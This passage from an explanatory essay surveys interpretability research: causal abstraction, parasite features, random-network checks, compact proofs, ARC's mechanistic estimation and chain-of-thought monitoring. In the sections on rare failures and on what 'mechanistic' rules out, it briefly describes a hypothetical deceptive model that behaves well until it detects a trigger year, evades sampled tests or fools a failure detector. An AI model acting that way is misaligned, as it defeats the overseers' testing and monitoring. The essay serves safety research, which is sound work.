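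Only the two larger models had learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size and scored 100% on models with random weights. The theorem does not cover the result for random weights, because those models break its last assumption. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training.

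The scores of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this might incline people to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, but they could not formally justify that inference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

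Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a nonlinear way, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score. The choice can also change what they conclude about where a variable is stored. In the network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, as if the variables had become harder to reach. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

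### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Parasite Features* with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

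Suppose the model keeps grammatical number along a separate direction from gender, where negative values lead to "is" and positive values to "are". Singular subjects have the value −0.5, so if we list gender first, "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5). A rotation can create a new coordinate at 45° to both directions. Copying the value of that coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" shifts the activations for "the man" by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the model now writes "are". This interchange intervention would suggest that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

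This is a *parasite feature*, which joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors prove that if both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first, some reversible linear map will pass the test. Rotations need stricter conditions. For example, if singular subjects had the value −1.5, the same swap would reach only −0.5 and the model would still write "is", but a general linear map could amplify the shift.

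The team then found parasite features in real models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they used a linear map to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This example is harmless because nobody would have proposed it as an explanation of the model. Their other main example is more worrying because it looks like a discovery. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and researchers had suggested that language models might use a similar variable. Researchers can test this by taking the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, and inserting it into 27 + 64. The answer should change from 91 to 81.

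Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues succeeded with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the resulting coordinates. They then moved the activations around this plane to see how the output changed. Problems with and without carrying were separated along one diagonal, but moving the activations along the other diagonal was what changed the answer by ten. When they did the same for genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

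They also deleted the plane. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the model barely needs the plane to add, even though the plane can be used to change the answer. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The two directions are also harder to call unrelated than those for gender and number, since carrying does add ten. Sutter and colleagues give no formal definition of causal independence between directions, so the verdict depends on the geometry and the deletion test.

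### Testing networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on a system known to have no relevant mechanism and seeing whether it still produces an explanation.

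Adebayo and colleagues ran an early version of this check in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. The maps could still look plausible after they randomised the network's weights.

The dead-salmon paper randomised all the weights in BERT, a language model, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. It shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network has learned anything about opinions.

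Researchers should therefore compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks, and not only with chance. This can take little compute. With B random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison would expose the nonlinear maps that scored 100% on untrained Pythia models, but it might miss the carrying feature, because that relied on a steering direction the model may have acquired only through training.

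*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer (μ), which explanations they will consider (E), and how they measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = 𝔼[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ], with q drawn from μ

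Here q(C) is the true answer to question q, which researchers get by experimenting on the network C, and Sₑ(q) is the answer explanation e gives. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1.

The explanation is identifiable if only one member of E has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. Otherwise, they should report all the members that fit equally well instead of picking one. For the small XOR network, that means reporting thousands of explanations. They should also say how uncertain the score is, since it usually comes from a sample of inputs and a partly random search for the map.

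None of this makes an explanation unique, but two changes could. Researchers can run more tests on the network, so that more explanations fail, or they can consider fewer kinds of explanation. Running fewer tests cannot help when some explanation already passes them all, because it can only let more explanations pass.

### Restricting the map and testing on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but do not think it makes causal abstraction useless. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that physical objects trivially carry out computations under a loose enough definition. Geiger and colleagues think a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, because the map gives genuine control over the network, at least in principle. However, they deny that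 every such implementation is a good explanation.

They argue that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. If the explanation is that the child uses a general algorithm, the child should also be able to do this with arrows pointing up and down. If the child can't, the explanation was too broad.

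Some evidence supports this standard. When Sutter and Minder's team tested their nonlinear maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the scores dropped sharply. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task.

A modest test of generalisation is not enough, because the parasite features passed tests on sentences and sums that the researchers had kept out of training. A useful test has to differ more from the training data, and nobody has established how much. Geiger and his co-authors expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task. They know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, which gives some support to using linear maps for those models. Small networks trained to repeat sequences, however,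 do store variables nonlinearly.

Researchers can also rule out differences that do not matter. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove that any reversible change to the coordinates within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other reversible change, except reordering the coordinates, breaks at least one of these abstractions.

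In their example of a harmful change, x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the change replaces x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and keeps y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but the intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy y₂ into y₁", which no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. By this standard, two explanations that use different coordinates for the same block do not conflict. The result assumes that researchers have already found the right blocks, which is much of the difficulty.

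### Using individual neurons as the map

The strictest restriction is to use the neurons as they are. Researchers had largely moved away from this because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Many turned to *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes neurons look more promising. In it, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. They used these neurons to trace circuits directly.

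If this finding holds widely, researchers can explain more of a language model without training a flexible map, which leaves much less room for error. A map that only selects neurons cannot act as a lookup table. It also cannot create the gender feature if gender and number each have their own neuron. Swapping the inert neuron changes nothing, and neither does swapping the number neuron, because "the man" and "the woman" are both singular.

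Even so, using neurons as the units does not make explanations unique, since all 45,702 explanations of the XOR network already used individual neurons or groups of them. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Many experiments, including the one on carrying, intervene on the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to, and findings about neurons in the MLP layers do not establish how it stores information. In small networks, neurons may be the wrong units, since maps that kept the neurons unchanged generally scored worst in the experiments on comparing pairs of objects.

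### Choosing the simpler explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability researchers to choose among explanations systematically, using *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation.

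Simplicity itself has several measures. An explanation may involve few entities, have a short description, or be the output of a short computer program, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If people can easily adjust an explanation to fit whatever they observe, its success means little. Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

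hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity.

This formula gives researchers a good reason to reject the maps in the triviality theorem, because a lookup table can fit perfectly but is extremely complex. The formula helps less with the XOR network, where every explanation fits perfectly. The first term is then log 1 = 0 for all of them, so only complexity can distinguish them. Many explanations can be equally simple, or simpler than anything a small edit would produce.

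Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. The dead-salmon paper describes a case where simplicity gives no basis for choosing between the two simplest explanations because they are mirror images of each other, as could happen if a network contained two interchangeable neurons.

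Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the preference for simplicity into something that a computer can optimise. They add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model from it:

L(model) = L(explanation) + L(model | explanation)

Gauderis and colleagues limit the error allowed for each part of the model that the explanation covers, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. Limiting the error for each part rules out explanations that get the outputs right but misdescribe the steps. But the length of an explanation depends on the language it uses and on what its reader already knows, as they acknowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, an approach that evaluates an explanation by what it helps to prove about a model's performance, because it takes many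 of the virtues of a good explanation into account.

### Doing without a unique explanation

Another response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues, who discuss this view without fully endorsing it, point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The dead-salmon paper also takes a pragmatic view, but it still calls for comparisons with random networks, because an explanation that scores well on a practical benchmark may still be an artefact.

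Whether the pragmatic view is adequate depends on the goal. The carrying feature is good enough for someone who only wants to change the answers to sums, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally adds or to predict which parts it could lose without making mistakes.

Safety claims often depend on such predictions. Networks can have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and when researchers disable one, another may take over. In the small XOR network, 85 circuits could each compute XOR alone, although in a network of that size they must overlap heavily. An engineer who finds a circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour has good evidence that the model is capable of it, but removing that circuit does not show that the model has lost the capability. To show that the behaviour is gone, the engineer has to look for other pathways and test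 the edited model, including on inputs unlike those that led to the first circuit.

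## Explanation as a proof or estimate of a network's performance

Anyone who fully understands a network should be able to work out how well it performs without running it. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how much of the network's performance people or programs can derive from it. The result can be a proof, which guarantees a minimum level of performance, or an estimate, which is a best guess. Explanations that describe different mechanisms can do equally well by this standard, so it fits the pragmatic view better than the search for a single correct algorithm.

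### How an explanation becomes a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove theorems of the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its correct label, M(t) is the model's output, and f scores that output. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the model's accuracy and b is the guaranteed minimum for that accuracy.

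Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a calculation, C, never overestimates the true accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a record of running C on one model's weights, which produces the lower bound b. The argument is short compared with the record, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps in C.

The explanation guides the design of C by showing which parts of the model matter and which details the calculation can skip. C uses the values that would reduce accuracy the most for everything it skips, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. This is an advantage over the flexible alignment maps that scored 100% on untrained networks, because a proof cannot overstate a network's accuracy.

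At one extreme, a proof can consist of running the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. At the other, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should give a high lower bound on accuracy from a short calculation.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from a different random seed. On average, the networks gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

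The team worked out the mechanism in one network and then confirmed it in the others. Each network has a single layer of *attention*, which assigns a weight to every number in the sequence and passes on the weighted mix. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 35, 7, for example, 40 gets nearly 500 times the weight of 35. The network then copies the most heavily weighted number to its output, so it outputs 40.

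The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, without using the mechanism. The team chose sequences of four numbers because this proof would have been impractical for longer ones.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention only mixes its inputs. If a network finds the 40 when 12 fills both remaining places before the last, and also when 35 fills them, it will find the 40 when one place holds 12 and the other holds 35. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network computes its answer) and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

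Even shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so these proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ | about 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ | about 2¹⁴ |
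| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2²¹ | about 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces the arithmetic by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is right.

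Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which the researchers interpret as a sign that short proofs require understanding. This pattern is partly a result of their method, because they used what they already knew about the mechanism to write the short proofs.

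Better evidence comes from comparing networks under the same type of proof. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The more accurate this assumption was for a network, the higher the bound tended to be. The relationship was loose, accounting for 41% of the variation in the clearest case, but it suggests that a bound can partly measure faithfulness, and few other tests of faithfulness rest on a theorem.

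### Why small errors weaken a proof

A proof has to use the worst case for anything it does not calculate, and those worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose the margin by which a network gets an answer right is the sum of two parts, and both depend on a variable y that is either 1 or 2. When y is 1, the parts are 0 and 10. When y is 2, they are 10 and 0. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only that the margin is at least 0.

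Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving whatever depends only on y from one part into the other before taking the minimums. In the example, this recovers the full margin of 10. When they left this step out of the sub-cubic proof, the average bound fell from 70% to 35%.

They found no such remedy for errors without a known structure. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices. When the team replaced each matrix with a simplified version, the individual errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the resulting bound worthless. Similarly, if 100 errors in a sum can each be as large as 0.01 in either direction, a proof must allow for a total error of 1, although independent errors of that size typically add up to about 0.1.

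Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, guarantees will be especially hard to obtain for current language models, which have many layers in which errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate how a network typically performs instead of proving a guarantee. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already looked for such an estimate for a similar model, measuring performance by the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

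### Explanation as a mechanistic estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on preventing AI systems from acting against human intentions. Its paper *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, defines an explanation of a trained model as a *mechanistic estimate* of the model's loss, the score that training tries to reduce. For simplicity, ARC mostly discusses accuracy instead.

An estimate is mechanistic if someone deduces it from the model's structure. Running a model on 1,000 random inputs and averaging the results is not mechanistic, because it relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a model chooses among ten numbers, someone can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights.

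ARC evaluates these estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, *surprise accounting*, counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-2,048 coincidence carries 11. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation itself relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation.

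ARC calls a model fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. Training selects unusual weights, so some coincidences are expected. A larger total means that the explanation leaves out the reason for something it treats as a coincidence.

### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and gives the position of the second-largest. The smallest network ARC analyses from this family reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it gives the position of the smaller one. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0.

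The network has two hidden neurons, u and v. ARC first rescales them in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. After the first number, the neurons hold

u₁ = max(0, x₀)  and  v₁ = max(0, −x₀)

After the second, they hold

u₂ = max(0, x₁ − a·u₁ + b·v₁)  and  v₂ = max(0, −x₁ + c·u₁ − d·v₁)

The network then computes a score for each position and chooses the higher one. The score for x₁ minus the score for x₀ is

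Δ = Q·v₂ − P·u₂

P and Q are positive, and each combines two of the four output weights. The network also has two input weights and four hidden weights, a, b, c and d, for a total of ten parameters. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative whenever x₁ is larger.

In the trained network, the weights a and d are below 1, while b and c are at least 1. The rest of the argument needs only algebra. Each neuron's output is either zero or positive, which divides the possible inputs into six regions, each with a simple formula for Δ.

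| Region | Δ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ below a·x₀ | Q(c·x₀ − x₁) | Always |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Almost always |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ above c·x₀ | P(a·x₀ − x₁) | Always |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ above d·x₀ | P(b·x₀ − x₁) | Always |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | (Pb + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Almost always |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ below b·x₀ | Q(d·x₀ − x₁) | Always |

In the first row, for instance, x₁ < a·x₀ < x₀. Since c is at least 1, c·x₀ − x₁ is positive, so the network correctly chooses x₁.

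The network can make errors only in the two middle regions, where the inputs are close together. It would make none there if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ were equal, but in the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048). The line where the network changes its answer therefore has a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048, while the correct line, x₁ = x₀, has a slope of 1. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope rotates a line by half that amount in radians, so the network is wrong in two wedges of about 1/4,096 radians each.

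Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the share of a full circle that the wedges cover:

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, whereas the deduction takes a handful of operations. The deduction also shows how to repair the network. If a, b, c and d all equal 1 and every output weight has size 1, the middle regions disappear and the network makes no errors.

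ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten parameters
- 4 bits for whether each of the four hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits. It could arguably be 36, because the third item follows from the second, since the ratio of the two coefficients in each outer region is a, b, c or d. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains about the accuracy itself.

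Whether 40 bits is low enough depends on how much optimisation went into the network, which ARC does not measure. ARC argues that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal. The only firm limit on the amount of optimisation is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each of the ten weights took up 32 bits. The verdict that the network is fully understood is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about training as well as the bit count.

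### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC next analysed a network with four hidden neurons and 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking its regions one by one would already be too long to count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. This produced two estimates that are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network but is less sure than for the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

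The method does not scale to a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, and so would the surprise in an explanation that checked every region. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

It found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it does not. If the numbers are 2, 5 and 3, the pair goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0), and its sum goes from 2 to 5 and stays there. Three more neurons use this pair to compute similar maximums, two of which leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum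 when the largest is left out.

ARC could use this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that reaches 99% accuracy, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions of the first five neurons are approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections. ARC therefore had an algorithm for the task and a partial account of the network, but it had not explained the network by its own definition, because it had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

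ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions.

No one appears to have met the challenge since. Keane sorted the neurons into comparators, "wave neurons" and other types, but wrote that his account was incomplete. When ARC announced a related contest later in 2026, it still described good methods for trained networks as challenging to design, "even for tiny models". Language models can easily do the tasks that AlgZoo networks perform, so ARC thinks understanding these networks is practically a precondition for fully understanding a language model.

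### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless believes that good mechanistic estimates always exist. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture, it says, there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights. For any tolerance ε, an estimator with access to this explanation would meet three conditions:

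1. It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, apart from a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling, on average over contexts c:
   𝔼_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼ₓ[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[ Varₓ M(c, x) ]
3. It is mechanistic.

M(c, x) is the output of the network with weights θ when c, the context, is one part of the input and x is the rest. An earlier version had no c, so the explanation could have just contained the answer. With c, the estimator has to find the average output for each of many contexts, and a short explanation cannot list all of those averages.

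One of ARC's examples shows why the conjecture might be true. A circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 about 49% of the time, although a quick analysis suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. But suppose only the first ten bits affect the output. An explanation that includes this fact lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact frequency.

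An explanation may exist but be impossible to find, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as the training itself. At worst, this would roughly double the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### Wide networks with random weights

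The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a standard type of dense network. The method takes a particular MLP with random weights and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running it.

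The calculation for a single unit shows the principle. Suppose a unit adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and come from a standard normal distribution, the sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

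In later layers, the sums are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues describe them with *cumulants*, statistics that begin with the mean and the covariance and whose higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. A higher K takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, where the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, with n the number of units per layer.

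Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is n times faster. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that ε is sufficiently small, and that the activation functions, which units apply to their sums, are polynomials. The experiments used more common activation functions and gave similar results.

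The advantage over sampling depends heavily on the network's depth. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the methods often do worse than sampling because ARC has not optimised its code.

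A public contest confirmed the difficulty with depth. In its first phase, which used networks with 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. The change was a sensible way to encourage work on those methods, but success in the second phase would be weaker evidence about deep networks.

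Training poses a larger problem. Low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a random network, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order ones important. The method would need to know which ones to follow. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of training. For now, the theorem covers only untrained networks, which have no practical use. The 432-parameter network is a better indication of how far the approach has come with trained ones.

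### Failures too rare to sample

ARC is interested in these estimates because safety testing can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about once a day. The failure could also become much more common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's work, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

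ARC's proposal starts with a *catastrophe detector*, C, a system that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is then

𝔼[ C(M(x)) ], with x drawn from D

where M is the model and D is the distribution of inputs. If developers could estimate this probability mechanistically, they could train the model to reduce it without ever having seen the failure happen. Ordinary training can't do this for an event that never appears among its samples.

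In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the conditions separately takes roughly three million samples, while observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸.

This saving is possible only if the three conditions are independent. If one cause makes all three hold together, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times greater than the estimate that assumes independence. Sampling each condition separately would not reveal the mistake. An explanation used this way therefore has to establish that the conditions are independent, because failures that look separate might share a cause, especially in a deceptive model.

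Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output unit's input exceeds a high threshold in their random networks. They compared their cumulant method with drawing 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of compute. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero, because the samples usually include no such events. The cumulant method had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

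This is good evidence that estimates from the weights can work for events too rare for sampling to find, but these events arise from the ordinary spread of a random network's outputs. A trained model's rare failure might come from a specific mechanism that responds only to an unusual input, and the method has not yet been shown to find one. The experiment also had a precise definition of failure and a known distribution of inputs. In practice, ARC would need a failure detector that a more capable model could not fool, which it acknowledges is a separate problem. It would also have to learn from data what people ask a model to do, because the weights don't reliably record future requests.

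### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC states that the third condition of the matching sampling principle has no formal definition. A later ARC overview gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator's initial estimate of a network's average output is 0, and it then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 on each. Without an explanation for these outputs, a mechanistic estimator should raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, while a sampling estimator would raise it to 1.

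The rule still leaves room for judgement. It allows an estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it does not generalise from them. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* let ARC award its contest prizes for new methods at its own discretion, with a preference for mechanistic ones. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can conclusively prove or refute the principle. This matters less for any particular estimator, because people can still measure its error and how much compute it uses. But ARC wants mechanistic estimates because a deceptive model could behave well on every sample, and only a clear rule would show that an estimator had not relied on such samples at any step.

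ARC's overview raises a more serious difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of the finished network could find a hidden failure. ARC proposes monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

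Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles weights in this way, so the argument concerns the worst case. But if ARC is right, a regulator who receives only the finished weights may be unable to verify the most important claims about a model without access to its training too. The regulator would also have to trust whatever produced the explanation, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check that an explanation is true. ARC relies instead on a guarantee of accuracy averaged over the randomness of training, which nobody has yet proved for any realistic network. ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying such structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

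### Explanations that only a program can read

ARC expects a full explanation to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible to people. A program would read it and return a number. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach but still calls the result an explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim's account would allow this, since it sets no limit on length. ARC's standard is stricter in one respect. A bare list of the weights would not count as a good explanation, because finding the average output from it would take an unreasonable amount of computation. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, would not accept an explanation that only a program can use.

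The disagreement matters because the two kinds of explanation protect against different mistakes. A reliable estimate of a known danger could be far better evidence than a story that a person finds convincing, since the story may be plausible but wrong. But an estimator measures only what someone has chosen to measure, so it does not help with requirements that nobody thought to list. A perfect estimator of how accurately the pneumonia network predicted deaths among past patients would have given an excellent score, and the doctors would have learned nothing about asthma from it.

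## A model's written reasoning as an explanation

ARC is willing to accept explanations that only a program can read, but many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, helps them solve harder problems. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to find out why a model acted as it did and whether it is about to do harm.

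Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a more credible explanation of that answer than a rationale written afterwards. A language model produces one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes each token from all those before it, so the written reasoning is part of what it computes the answer from. But each token takes a full pass through the network, and the text records only the resulting token. A model may in effect settle on an answer before writing anything, and then write reasons that fit it.

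### Three standards for the same text

Whether the text explains the answer depends on the standard:

- *Faithfulness*: the text reflects what caused the answer.
- *Simulatability*: someone who reads the text can predict the model's answers to related questions. Lipton used the word more strictly, for models whose whole calculation a person can work through.
- *Monitorability*: someone who reads the text can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating.

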